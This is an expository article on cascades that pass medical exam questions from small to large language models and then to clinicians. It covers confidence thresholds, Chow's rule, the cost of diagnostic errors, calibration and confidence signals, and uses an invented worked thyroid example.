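# Cascaded routing between language models and human experts in medical question answering

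## How a medical question passes from a model to a clinician

A cascade passes a question along a fixed sequence of answerers, cheapest first, and moves on only when confidence in the current answer is too low. In medical question answering the usual order is a small language model, then a larger one, then a clinician (a doctor or another qualified health professional). This order is meant mostly to save money. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, observe that on many tasks small models answer most questions correctly, so sending every question to the largest model is wasteful. But the largest models also make mistakes, and in medicine a mistake can be far worse than using a few minutes of a clinician's time.

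Much of the research on such systems uses multiple-choice exam questions, because an answer key then settles whether an answer is right.

### What a language model does with an exam question

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the input is the question, the lettered options and an instruction to choose one. Software can then choose the answer by taking the most probable of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". Alternatively, the model writes out some reasoning and ends with a letter, which a separate program finds in the text.

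Finding the letter in a model's response can be difficult. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks for *Medmarks* and noticed in early trials that correct answers were losing marks for their format. Even GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their final grading program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. They also found that the order of the options can change a model's answer, especially in small models.

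### MedQA and MedMCQA

Two sets of exam questions recur throughout this research. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built one of them, MedQA, from medical board exams. Its English part follows the US Medical Licensing Examination and mixes questions from real exams and mock tests. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient, often at length, and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test to order. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each question to stay within fair-use law, leaving four. A five-option version is also in use. Results on the two versions are not directly comparable, because blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 20% with five.

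*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a much larger set of questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests. Candidates for these exams already hold a medical degree. The questions cover 21 subjects, and most fit on one line.

| | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,723 | 193,155 |
| For training | 10,178 | 182,822 |
| For development | 1,272 | 4,183 |
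| For testing | 1,273 | 6,150 |
| Options per question | 4 | 4 |
| Average question length | 117 tokens | 13 tokens |
| Best accuracy at publication | 36.7% | 47% |
| Mean accuracy in Medmarks (2026) | 78.4% | 65.6% |

The means in the last row include many small models. Warner and colleagues say frontier models have largely mastered questions that test basic medical recall. For comparison with humans, Pal and colleagues put the average mark of the top candidates in the Indian exams at 90%.

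### One question, step by step

The following question is invented, in the style of MedQA, and so are all the numbers attached to it.

> A 31-year-old woman has had palpitations, a tremor and weight loss for three weeks. She gave birth four months ago and is not breastfeeding. Her thyroid gland is slightly enlarged but not tender. Blood tests show high thyroid hormone and very low thyroid-stimulating hormone. On a scan, the gland takes up almost no radioactive iodine. Which treatment is most appropriate? (A) Methimazole (B) Propranolol (C) Radioactive iodine (D) Prednisone

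The right answer is B. After some births, the thyroid becomes inflamed and leaks stored hormone. Methimazole blocks the production of new hormone, so it does little here, whereas propranolol eases the symptoms until the leak stops. The question is easy to get wrong because the same symptoms usually point to an overactive gland, for which methimazole is a standard drug.

The small model answers first. It gives option A a probability of 0.48 and option B 0.40, so its answer is A, with a confidence score of 0.48. A confidence score is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. The cascade's designers set the small model's threshold at 0.80, and any question with a lower score goes to the next stage, as this one does.

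The large model now answers the same question and chooses B, with a score of 0.74. Its threshold is 0.85 because it is the last model in the cascade. The score is below the threshold, so the system withholds the answer and sends the question to a clinician, who recognises the inflamed gland and also answers B.

In this example the clinician only confirmed the answer, but no one could have predicted that from the score of 0.74. It is more worrying when a question that needs a clinician never reaches one. If the small model had given methimazole a probability of 0.90, the cascade would have returned the wrong drug at the first step, and neither the large model nor the clinician would have seen the question.

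### Defer, abstain, escalate

In this example, the system deferred when it passed the question from the small model to the large one, abstained when it withheld the large model's answer, and escalated when it sent the question to the clinician.

A cascade that abstains from a question often escalates it too, but not always. In Zellinger and colleagues' experiments, a cascade that abstains returns an empty answer, and the question goes no further. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, send such questions to a human expert, who forms the third tier of their system. A hospital would need the second arrangement, because the patient's problem remains when the software returns no answer.

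A low score can also lead the cascade to abstain instead of deferring to a larger model. Zellinger and colleagues set two thresholds for every model except the last. The cascade defers when the score falls between them and abstains when it falls below the lower one, without running the larger model. If the small model's lower threshold were 0.30, the thyroid question, at 0.48, would still go to the large model, but the cascade would abstain on a question at 0.27, which is barely better than a guess among four options.

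Published work uses these terms more loosely. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "escalating" for moving to a larger model, and research on "learning to defer" includes handing cases to people.

Deferring to a larger model is worthwhile only if it does better on the questions that the small one fails. Warner and colleagues found that larger models usually beat smaller ones, with exceptions such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which outscored the average model of the next size class. The advantage of size also varied with difficulty. On an easy set of medical coding questions, the large open models averaged 94.5% and the smallest 41.4%. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the automatically graded sets, the figures were about 29% and 15%. This suggests that a second model helps least on the hardest questions, leaving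 more of them for the clinician.

### Routers

A router also chooses among models, but before any of them has answered. Given the thyroid question, a router would examine the text, perhaps its length or subject, and send it to either the small model or the large one, and that model's answer would be final.

In *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues grouped questions by the content of their text and used the groups to select a model for each new question. They report that this method beat the best individual model by about six percentage points on MedMCQA and just under one on MedQA. However, its accuracy was only about 38% on both sets, and OpenAI's GPT-4 alone scored 71% on a sample of MedMCQA questions in the same study.

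A router needs only one answer, but it has to predict from the question alone how well a model will do. A cascade decides whether to defer after it has an answer and a confidence score, so each deferral requires a second answer. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, and that a conventional cascade cannot choose freely which model comes next. The paper proposes a system that combines the two designs and, after each answer, can stop or call any model it has not yet used.

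### What escalation is not

If a clinician reviewed every answer, they would see the thyroid question whatever its score and might catch a confident recommendation of methimazole. Under escalation, nobody checks the confident answers, but people handle only a small number of cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists this smaller caseload among the main benefits of letting a model abstain.

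In a cascade, the system itself passes the question to a clinician who is available to receive it. A chatbot that tells a patient to see a doctor is not escalating, because that advice is part of its answer and the question reaches a clinician only if the patient makes an appointment. Even then, the clinician may know nothing of the exchange.

### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers without a clinician. Suppose a cascade answers 1,000 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions itself and gets 60 of those wrong. Its coverage is 79% and its error rate on answered questions is 6%. Raising the thresholds would normally lower both figures. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage as the thresholds change.

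Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often answers are right, so that about 80% of all answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Scores are often miscalibrated, a problem that came up in 75% of the studies of routing and cascading among models that Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) examined for their systematic review, *Not Every Input Needs Everything*. On five datasets of programming, mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports a better trade-off between accuracy and use of the small model when the cascade based its handovers on calibrated scores instead of raw ones.

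Even a well-calibrated model can be wrong for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer or the model has not learned the pattern, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. The thyroid question is ambiguous, with two options close together. Novel cases are riskier for a cascade because a model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar material without its confidence score reflecting it.

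### From character recognition to language models

The idea of a machine that declines to answer predates language models by half a century. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines meant to read printed characters in business documents. A smudged character could go to a person instead of being recorded as the wrong letter. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for rejecting cases and described how errors fall as rejections rise. Researchers came to call the option of declining to answer a "reject option".

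The later name for this is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method rejects as many cases as necessary to meet it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method accepted almost 60% of cases and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses in at most 2% of them.

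Cascades of language models, by contrast, were developed to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) proposed one when fees for commercial models differed by as much as a factor of a hundred. Its system could match GPT-4, then the best single model, at up to 98% lower cost. When confidence was low, cascades of this kind called a stronger model instead of abstaining. Zellinger and colleagues combined cascading with abstention in 2025, and Fanconi and van der Schaar did so the same year with a human expert at the end.

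### Errors, computing cost and clinicians' time

Every such design trades off wrong answers, the cost of running the models, and clinicians' time. Higher thresholds for deferring generally reduce errors but raise computing costs. Higher thresholds for abstaining reduce the errors the system returns but send more questions to clinicians. Zellinger and colleagues call one cascade better than another outright only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. For many pairs of designs, neither is better outright, and the choice depends on how much an error matters compared with an hour of a clinician's time.

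One way to decide which questions a model should pass to a clinician is to fix in advance either the error rate or the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions for a single model. The first finds the highest coverage that keeps errors below a set maximum rate, which would suit a clinic with a safety standard to meet. The second finds the lowest error rate for a set minimum coverage and would suit a clinic with limited staff hours.

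The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Zellinger and colleagues use the share of questions on which the system abstains, so a one-line question about a drug's side effect counts the same as a long patient history. They also count an error only when the system returns an answer, which leaves out any mistakes clinicians make on the questions passed to them.

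## The confidence threshold and how stakes move it

Once a model has answered, a cascade can either return the answer or escalate the question, and both choices can end in an error. Comparing them takes four quantities: the probability p that the model is right, the probability h that the clinician would be right, the price of an error L, and the consultation cost c. Returning the answer costs (1 − p)L on average. Escalating costs c + (1 − h)L, because someone has to pay for the clinician's time and the clinician may be wrong too. So escalating is cheaper when

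> (1 − p)L > c + (1 − h)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

> p < h − c/L

The threshold is therefore h − c/L. It excludes the cost of running the model, because that money is already spent when the cascade decides whether to consult an expert.

### Chow's rule and the fallible clinician

If the clinician is always right, h equals 1 and the cascade should escalate when p is below 1 − c/L. This is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it with a loss of 1 for an error and a loss for rejection that can vary by case.

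Chow's rule has no term for the person who takes over, but *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that a fixed rejection cost can stand in for an expert's known accuracy. A free clinician who is right 90% of the time and a perfect one whose fee is a tenth of L, the loss from an error, both give a threshold of 0.9. If L rises, the perfect clinician's fee becomes smaller relative to L and the threshold rises, while the threshold for the free clinician stays at 0.9 because they still get one question in ten wrong.

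Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a cascade of two models does best to defer when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of running the second, measured in units of one error. Replacing the second model with a clinician gives the formula above.

The table below assumes a consultation costs $50, the price of 15 minutes of a clinician's time at $200 an hour. The last column is for the earlier thyroid question and uses the large model's score of 0.74 as the true p.

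| Price of error (L) | c/L | Threshold if h = 1 | Threshold if h = 0.9 | Value of escalating the thyroid question if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $333 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.75 | $3 |
| $1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | $110 |
| $10,000 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.895 | $1,550 |

As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards h. The threshold approaches 1 only if the clinician is perfect. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, escalating a question the model has a 91% chance of answering correctly is not justified, however large L is.

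The value of one escalation is the difference between the two expected costs:

> (h − p)L − c

For the thyroid question, the clinician's advantage over the model, h − p, is 0.16. If an error costs $1,000, that advantage is worth $160, which is the most anyone should pay for the consultation. After the $50 fee, $110 remains. If an error costs $10,000, the advantage is worth $1,600. The value of the clinician's answer rises in proportion to L whenever the clinician is more likely to be right. Where the model is more likely to be right, h − p is negative and higher stakes make escalation worse. If p is 0.93 and h is 0.9, escalating loses $80 at $1,000 an error and $350 at $10,000.

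Some errors cost too little to justify a consultation, however unsure the model is. On a question with four options, the most probable option always has a probability of at least 0.25, so even a perfect clinician charging $50 is worth consulting only if an error costs more than about $67.

### The price of abstention

Some designs attach a single price to abstaining, without separate terms for the clinician's fee and accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define three prices as what the organisation running a system would pay to avoid one wrong answer (the price of error), to get an answer one second sooner (the price of latency), and to avoid one unanswered question (the price of abstention). Adding these to the cost of running the models gives a single dollar figure, so a designer can compare a cheap, error-prone system with an expensive, accurate one.

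If every abstention leads to a consultation, the price of abstention should equal c + (1 − h)L, so it depends on the price of error. With h at 0.9 and c at $50, abstaining costs $150 when an error costs $1,000 and $1,050 when an error costs $10,000. A designer who raised the price of error to $10,000 but left the price of abstention at $150 would get a threshold of 0.985 instead of the correct 0.895. Many of the extra questions sent to a clinician would be ones the model was more likely to answer correctly.

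In their work on early abstention, Zellinger and colleagues express the price of abstention as a fraction of the price of an error. In the same example, this fraction falls only from 0.15 to 0.105 when the price of an error rises tenfold. It can never go below 0.1, the clinician's error rate.

### Putting a price on a wrong diagnosis

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a diagnostic error from American malpractice data, as an example for other industries to adapt. Their calculation has four inputs:

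1. A malpractice suit costs $500,000. This rounds up an average payout of $485,348 from Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*.
2. Two thirds of suits follow a genuine medical error, a figure that also comes from Studdert and colleagues.
3. One diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit. Jena, Seabury and colleagues (2011), in *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty*, found that 7.4% of physicians face a claim each year, or one claim per physician every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, a physician makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time.
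4. One diagnosis in 100 is wrong. Zellinger and Thomson start from an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year, and lower it because many people receive several diagnoses a year.

By Bayes' theorem, these figures give a 1 in 1,500 probability that an error leads to a suit ((2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100). Multiplying that by $500,000 gives $333 per error.

Zellinger and Thomson introduce their estimate of the cost of an error as "about $1,000", but later give a range of $100 to $1,000. With a perfect clinician and a $50 fee, the model can answer with up to a 15% chance of being wrong if an error costs $333, but only up to 5% if it costs $1,000.

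The inputs are also mismatched. The average payout covers only claims that ended in payment, which were 56% of those Studdert and colleagues examined. The 7.4% counts every claim, and Jena and colleagues found that 78% of claims led to no payment. Only 1.6% of physicians a year had a claim that ended in payment, and the mean payment was $274,887. Using those two figures in the same formula lowers the price of an error from $333 to about $40. Insurers also have to defend the claims they do not pay, at an average of $52,521 per claim in Studdert and colleagues' sample, and including that expense raises the price to about $75.

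If an error costs $40, a $50 consultation is never worth buying, even when the model is guessing. If an error costs $75 and the clinician is perfect, the confidence threshold is 0.33. No hospital would accept either policy, because the calculation measures only legal liability, and most harm to patients never becomes a liability. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most patients injured by negligence do not sue. If one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, the formula assigns no cost to the harm from the other 1,499.

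Even among patients who sue, payment is a poor guide to whether there was an error. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, 27% of claims for injuries caused by error received no compensation, while 28% of claims for injuries without error did receive it. A 2026 analysis of US payment records, *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, describes payment as a legal and financial outcome that is only weakly connected to injury and error.

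Estimating the cost of an error from patient harm gives a much higher figure. A 2024 review, *Framing diagnostic error*, cites an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. That is about one serious harm for every 19 errors. If each serious harm costs the same $500,000, the average error costs about $26,000, nearly 80 times the malpractice figure. This estimate is also rough, because emergency patients are sicker than most and a typical court settlement doesn't measure the value of someone's health.

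Once the price of an error, L, exceeds about $1,000, its exact value has little effect on the threshold. With the clinician's accuracy, h, at 0.9, raising L from $1,000 to $26,000 moves the threshold only from 0.85 to about 0.90. Overestimating h by five percentage points would move it just as far, so in this range measuring h well is more useful than refining L. Below $1,000, L matters much more, and at $100 the threshold would be 0.40.

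Any single price for a diagnostic error is also an average over very different errors. The 2026 study *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients. Nine of the 52 came to no harm, eight suffered minor harm, 30 moderate harm and five major harm. Malpractice payments also vary widely. Jena and colleagues' median payment of $111,749 is less than half their mean, and the average ranged from about $118,000 in dermatology to $521,000 in paediatrics.

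### When one large model beats a cascade

Zellinger and Thomson used their prices to test whether a cascade of two models is worth having. They took the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition-style math problems, and built three cascades. These started with Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1, and all three ended with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. After answering, the first model was asked whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" served as the confidence score. They used 250 questions to choose the thresholds and another 250 for testing.

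When waiting cost nothing and the cost of an error, L, was above about $0.10, sending every question straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade. The most expensive models cost $0.01 to $0.10 a question, so a first model can save at most that much, while every extra error it lets through costs L. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually deploy the most powerful model available, and that avoiding cascades may be preferable for medical diagnosis.

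The result has two exceptions. Cascades do better when time is valuable, because the first model answers faster than Qwen3. With waiting priced at $0.50 a minute, the error price at which Qwen3 alone became the better choice rose to $10, and at $10 a minute it rose to $1,000. The choice of first model also mattered. The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including some with errors priced at $10,000, even though Llama 3.1 405B was worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B.

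Llama 3.1 405B was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson show why that counts by splitting a cascade's error rate into parts:

> cascade's error rate = error rate if it deferred at random + Cov(deferral, large model's error) − Cov(deferral, small model's error)

"Cov" is the covariance, which is positive when two things happen together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a small model gets 30% of questions wrong, a large one gets 10% wrong, and the cascade defers 40% of questions. Deferring at random would give a 22% error rate. If the deferred questions include three quarters of the small model's mistakes, the last term lowers the error rate by 10.5 percentage points. The deferred questions are probably harder for the large model too. If the large model gets 15% of them wrong, the middle term adds two points, for an error rate of 13.5%.

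Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was. Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small, because the model was given the correct answer when grading. They also note that the models' training data may have included similar questions.

These results are not evidence against a clinician tier, because the experiment included no people and did not allow the system to abstain. It found that placing a cheap model in front of a slightly more expensive one is seldom worthwhile, but a $50 consultation costs at least 500 times as much as a call to either model. The equivalent step would be to drop the model and send every question to a clinician, which makes sense only if p is below h − c/L for almost every question. With a perfect clinician, a model that is 97% likely to be right on a question should still answer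 it unless an error costs more than about $1,667. If the clinician is right only 90% of the time, the model should answer it however much an error costs.

The confidence score is still important when the second answerer is a clinician. The covariance formula still holds, and its middle term then depends on how much worse clinicians do on questions that are hard for models.

### Do higher stakes call for more escalation?

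A higher L raises the threshold, which appears to support escalating more often when errors do more harm. This argument depends on four premises, each of which can fail in a medical cascade: p is calibrated, the clinician is more likely than the model to be right on the question at hand, the burden of a consultation stays the same as the queue grows, and every error does the same harm.

#### When p is not calibrated

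Chow's rule compares a threshold with the true probability that the answer is right, but a cascade can only estimate that probability. Hendrickx and colleagues warn against relying on the rule when a system has to estimate its confidence scores from data, because the estimates are inexact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) goes further and states that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice.

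A model's confidence score can be well above its actual accuracy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each MedMCQA question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers matched, the score was 1.0, but the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time and the 0.6-billion-parameter model 68%. Below 1.0, accuracy hardly varied with the score.

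Suppose a cascade treats that 1.0 as accurate when p is really 0.79 and h is 0.9. If an error costs $333, this does no harm, because returning the answer is still the right choice. At $1,000 the cascade loses $60 on each such question by failing to escalate, and at $10,000 it loses $1,050. Raising the threshold cannot help, because a score of 1.0 passes every threshold. A higher error cost would send more of the doubtful questions to clinicians, but the cascade would still return the model's confident mistakes.

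In Saketos and colleagues' simulation, a policy that treated the model's confidence scores as calibrated had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best method, which learned the scores' real accuracy from clinicians' answers. A system that learns this way can check the model's answers only on the questions it escalates, so if it stops escalating questions with a certain score, it gets no further evidence about whether that score is reliable. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for every score and escalates until the evidence supports a higher one.

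Very high thresholds also require more precision than the usual tests can provide. With a perfect clinician and an error price of $10,000, the cascade has to distinguish answers that are 99.5% reliable from those that are slightly less so. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, an error rate of 0.5% means about six wrong answers, and a rate of 0.3% means about four.

#### When the clinician is no better

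Using a fixed threshold means treating h, the second answerer's chance of error, as the same for every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is harmless if h really is constant, or more generally if the second answerer offers the largest improvement on the questions where the first is least confident. It fails when the second answerer is a specialist who does well on some questions and badly on others.

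Clinicians are specialists in this sense. Suppose p is 0.60 for two questions, one in the clinician's field, where h is 0.95, and one about a rare disease the clinician has never treated, where h is 0.55. If an error costs $1,000 and a consultation costs $50, escalating the first question gains $300 and escalating the second loses $100. If an error costs $10,000, the gain is $3,450 and the loss is $550. A single threshold would treat the two questions identically at either error cost, although the higher cost strengthens the case for escalating the first and weakens it for the second. A better rule would estimate h for each question, or send the question to a clinician in the right field.

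Escalation is also wasted on questions that nobody can answer reliably. Jitkrittum and colleagues give the example of data with wrong labels, where both models score at chance. The first model's low confidence triggers a deferral, and the second model uses more compute without being right more often. Similarly, a medical question may omit the finding needed to answer it.

The expert's accuracy, h, can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that when consultations are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If a clinician's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8 late in a long shift, the threshold should also fall by 0.1, however serious an error would be. The assumption that clinicians do better than models needs checking too. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues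 (2025) found that generalist physicians scored below leading models on written consultation cases.

#### When the queue grows

A clinician can answer only one question at a time, so each escalation delays later ones. If each question already in the queue adds $5 to the cost of a new consultation, 20 waiting questions raise c from $50 to $150. If an error costs $1,000 and h is 0.9, the threshold then falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

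*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) is an earlier study of systems in which people can review only a limited number of cases. Saketos and colleagues worked out the best policy for questions queuing for experts who are always right. Their policy replaces the consultation cost in Chow's rule with a marginal cost, which includes the fee and the expected cost of the extra waiting that one more question causes for itself and those behind it. This marginal cost rises as the queue grows, so the threshold falls. In their main simulation, a question arrived in every round, the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round, and the queue held up to eight. A consultation cost a quarter as much as an error, so the threshold would have been 0.75 without a queue. With the queue, their formula puts it at no more than 0.69 even when no questions are waiting, and the system cannot escalate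 at all when all eight places are taken.

When the number of clinicians is fixed, higher stakes may not change the threshold. If clinicians can take 35 questions in every 100 and are already fully occupied, they will still take 35 when errors become ten times as harmful. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that capping the share of deferred questions is equivalent to adding a penalty for each deferral. When every error does ten times as much harm, a place in the queue becomes ten times as valuable, so c/L and the threshold stay the same. The higher value of each place is a good reason to hire more clinicians, but it isn't a reason to change the threshold before they arrive.

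#### When errors differ in severity

When some errors cost more than others, L should be the cost of an error on the question being asked. Suppose an error costs $100 on nine questions in ten and $9,100 on the tenth. The average is $1,000, which gives a threshold of 0.85 when h is 0.9 and c is $50. Using each question's own error cost instead gives thresholds of 0.40 for the minor questions and 0.894 for the serious ones. On a minor question with p at 0.70, the 0.85 threshold leads to a consultation that costs $30 more than its expected benefit. On a serious question with p at 0.87, it skips a consultation whose expected benefit exceeds the fee by $223.

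Severity also affects which questions clinicians should answer first when they are busy. A cascade that sorts its queue by lowest confidence first would put a question with p at 0.60 ahead of one with p at 0.85. If an error costs $500 on the first question and $10,000 on the second, a clinician who is right 90% of the time saves an expected $150 on the first and $500 on the second, so the clinician should answer the second one first.

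The cost of a mistake can depend on the answer as well as the question. Telling someone with a heart attack to go home is far worse than admitting someone who is well. Suppose the first mistake costs $10,000, the second costs $1,000, and consulting a clinician who is always right costs $50. The cascade should then send the patient home only if its confidence that this is safe is at least 99.5%, but it can admit the patient if its confidence that going home is unsafe is at least 95%. It should refer all other cases to the clinician. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes methods of this kind for choices between two answers, with a pair of thresholds chosen to minimise the total cost.

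Adjusting the threshold to the stakes requires someone to judge how serious an error would be, which is laborious. To test medical advice, Wu and colleagues used 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for help. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, producing 12,747 ratings, and the scores gave increasing weight to mild, moderate and severe errors. A working cascade would have to estimate how serious an error on each new question would be, and it could get that estimate wrong as well as the answer.

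#### When waiting does harm

The value of an escalation also depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime. Wu and colleagues included a comparison in which the physician took none of the possible actions. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. If a cascade had abstained on all these cases and nobody had stepped in, it would therefore have risked severe harm in more cases than the worst system's advice did. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were also omissions of something the patient needed.

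Escalation normally brings a delay and not permanent inaction, so the cost is smaller, but it can grow with the stakes. Suppose waiting for the clinician does harm worth a fraction d of an error. The cost of escalating becomes c + dL + (1 − h)L, and the threshold becomes

> h − d − c/L

As L rises, this threshold approaches h − d. The value of d may be close to zero for a routine question but large for a suspected stroke, because treatment works less well with every hour lost. In the thyroid example, with p at 0.74, h at 0.9 and errors at $10,000, escalating was worth $1,550. If waiting did a fifth as much harm as a wrong answer (d = 0.2), the same escalation would lose $450, and it would lose more if errors cost more.

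A cascade can reduce d by returning the model's answer immediately, marked as provisional, and asking the clinician to confirm or correct it. This helps when the first step is easy to reverse, such as starting a drug that the clinician can stop an hour later, but not with surgery or a patient who has already gone home.

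## Estimating whether a model's answer is right

All these calculations depend on p, which a cascade has to estimate with a confidence score. Researchers have tried five main ways to produce this score. They differ in how much they cost to run and in whether they need token probabilities, which some companies withhold from customers.

| Signal | How the system obtains it | Extra cost | Needs token probabilities? |
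|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Reads the probability of the chosen letter | Almost none | Yes |
| Token entropy | Measures how widely probability spreads over the letters | Almost none | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | Asks the question several times and counts matching answers | One full answer per extra sample | No |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | A few tokens or one short call | No |
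| Surrogate token probability | Asks a model whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of YES and NO | One short call | Yes, from the model that does the checking |

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to escalate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and reports a confidence of 0.90 on every one. The score is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. If clinicians have time to review 20 questions, the cascade can only pick them at random, and they will contain two of the ten errors on average.

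The second model assigns a score of 0.99 to its answers on 80 questions, and all of them are right. It assigns 0.80 to its answers on the other 20, but only half of those are right, so the score is miscalibrated. Escalating those 20 questions still catches all ten errors.

The second model's score has better discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first model, which is no better than chance, and 0.94 for the second.

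The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. With answers grouped into bins by score, it is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by the fraction of all answers it contains. The error is 0 for the first model and 0.068 for the second (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30).

A clinic that escalates the 20 questions its model is least certain about each day needs only good discrimination, but one that sets a threshold based on how serious an error would be also needs good calibration. Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A designer who learns that answers scored 0.80 are right only half the time can convert the scores, but no conversion can separate right answers from wrong ones if they all scored 0.90.

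### Answer-token probability and entropy

Before a model writes a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, give the standard formula for converting the logits of the answer letters into probabilities:

> p(A) = e^(logit of A) ÷ (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B) + e^(logit of C) + e^(logit of D))

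In the earlier thyroid example, the small model gave A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.40. Suppose it gave D 0.08 and C 0.04. The answer-token probability is then 0.48, the figure for the chosen letter. Token entropy uses all four:

> H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer letter has all the probability and 2 bits when four letters share it equally. In this example, A has a probability of 0.48 and the entropy is 1.51 bits. If B, C and D had shared the remaining 0.52 equally, the entropy would be 1.82 bits, although the top probability would be the same.

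This extra detail seems to add little in practice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and asked for an answer letter and a confidence rating. Token probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-4. Token probability and stated confidence differed more, as the table below shows for four models. Its last two columns give the accuracy of answers whose token probability was above or below the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

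| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. At its probability cut-off, a cascade would return the model's answers to about 72 of every 100 questions, with one or two wrong, and send the other 28 to a human expert. GPT-4o would have answered about 19 of those 28 correctly. Results would probably be slightly worse on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs to suit these ones. GPT-4o's cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 0.99 counted as doubtful.

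Confidence cut-offs do not transfer from one model to another. *TCMQA* (2026), a set of questions on traditional Chinese medicine, includes a test of confidence based on the margin between answer tokens. It reports that accuracy rose with the margin in every model family, but the scale differed so much that the same margin meant different things in different models.

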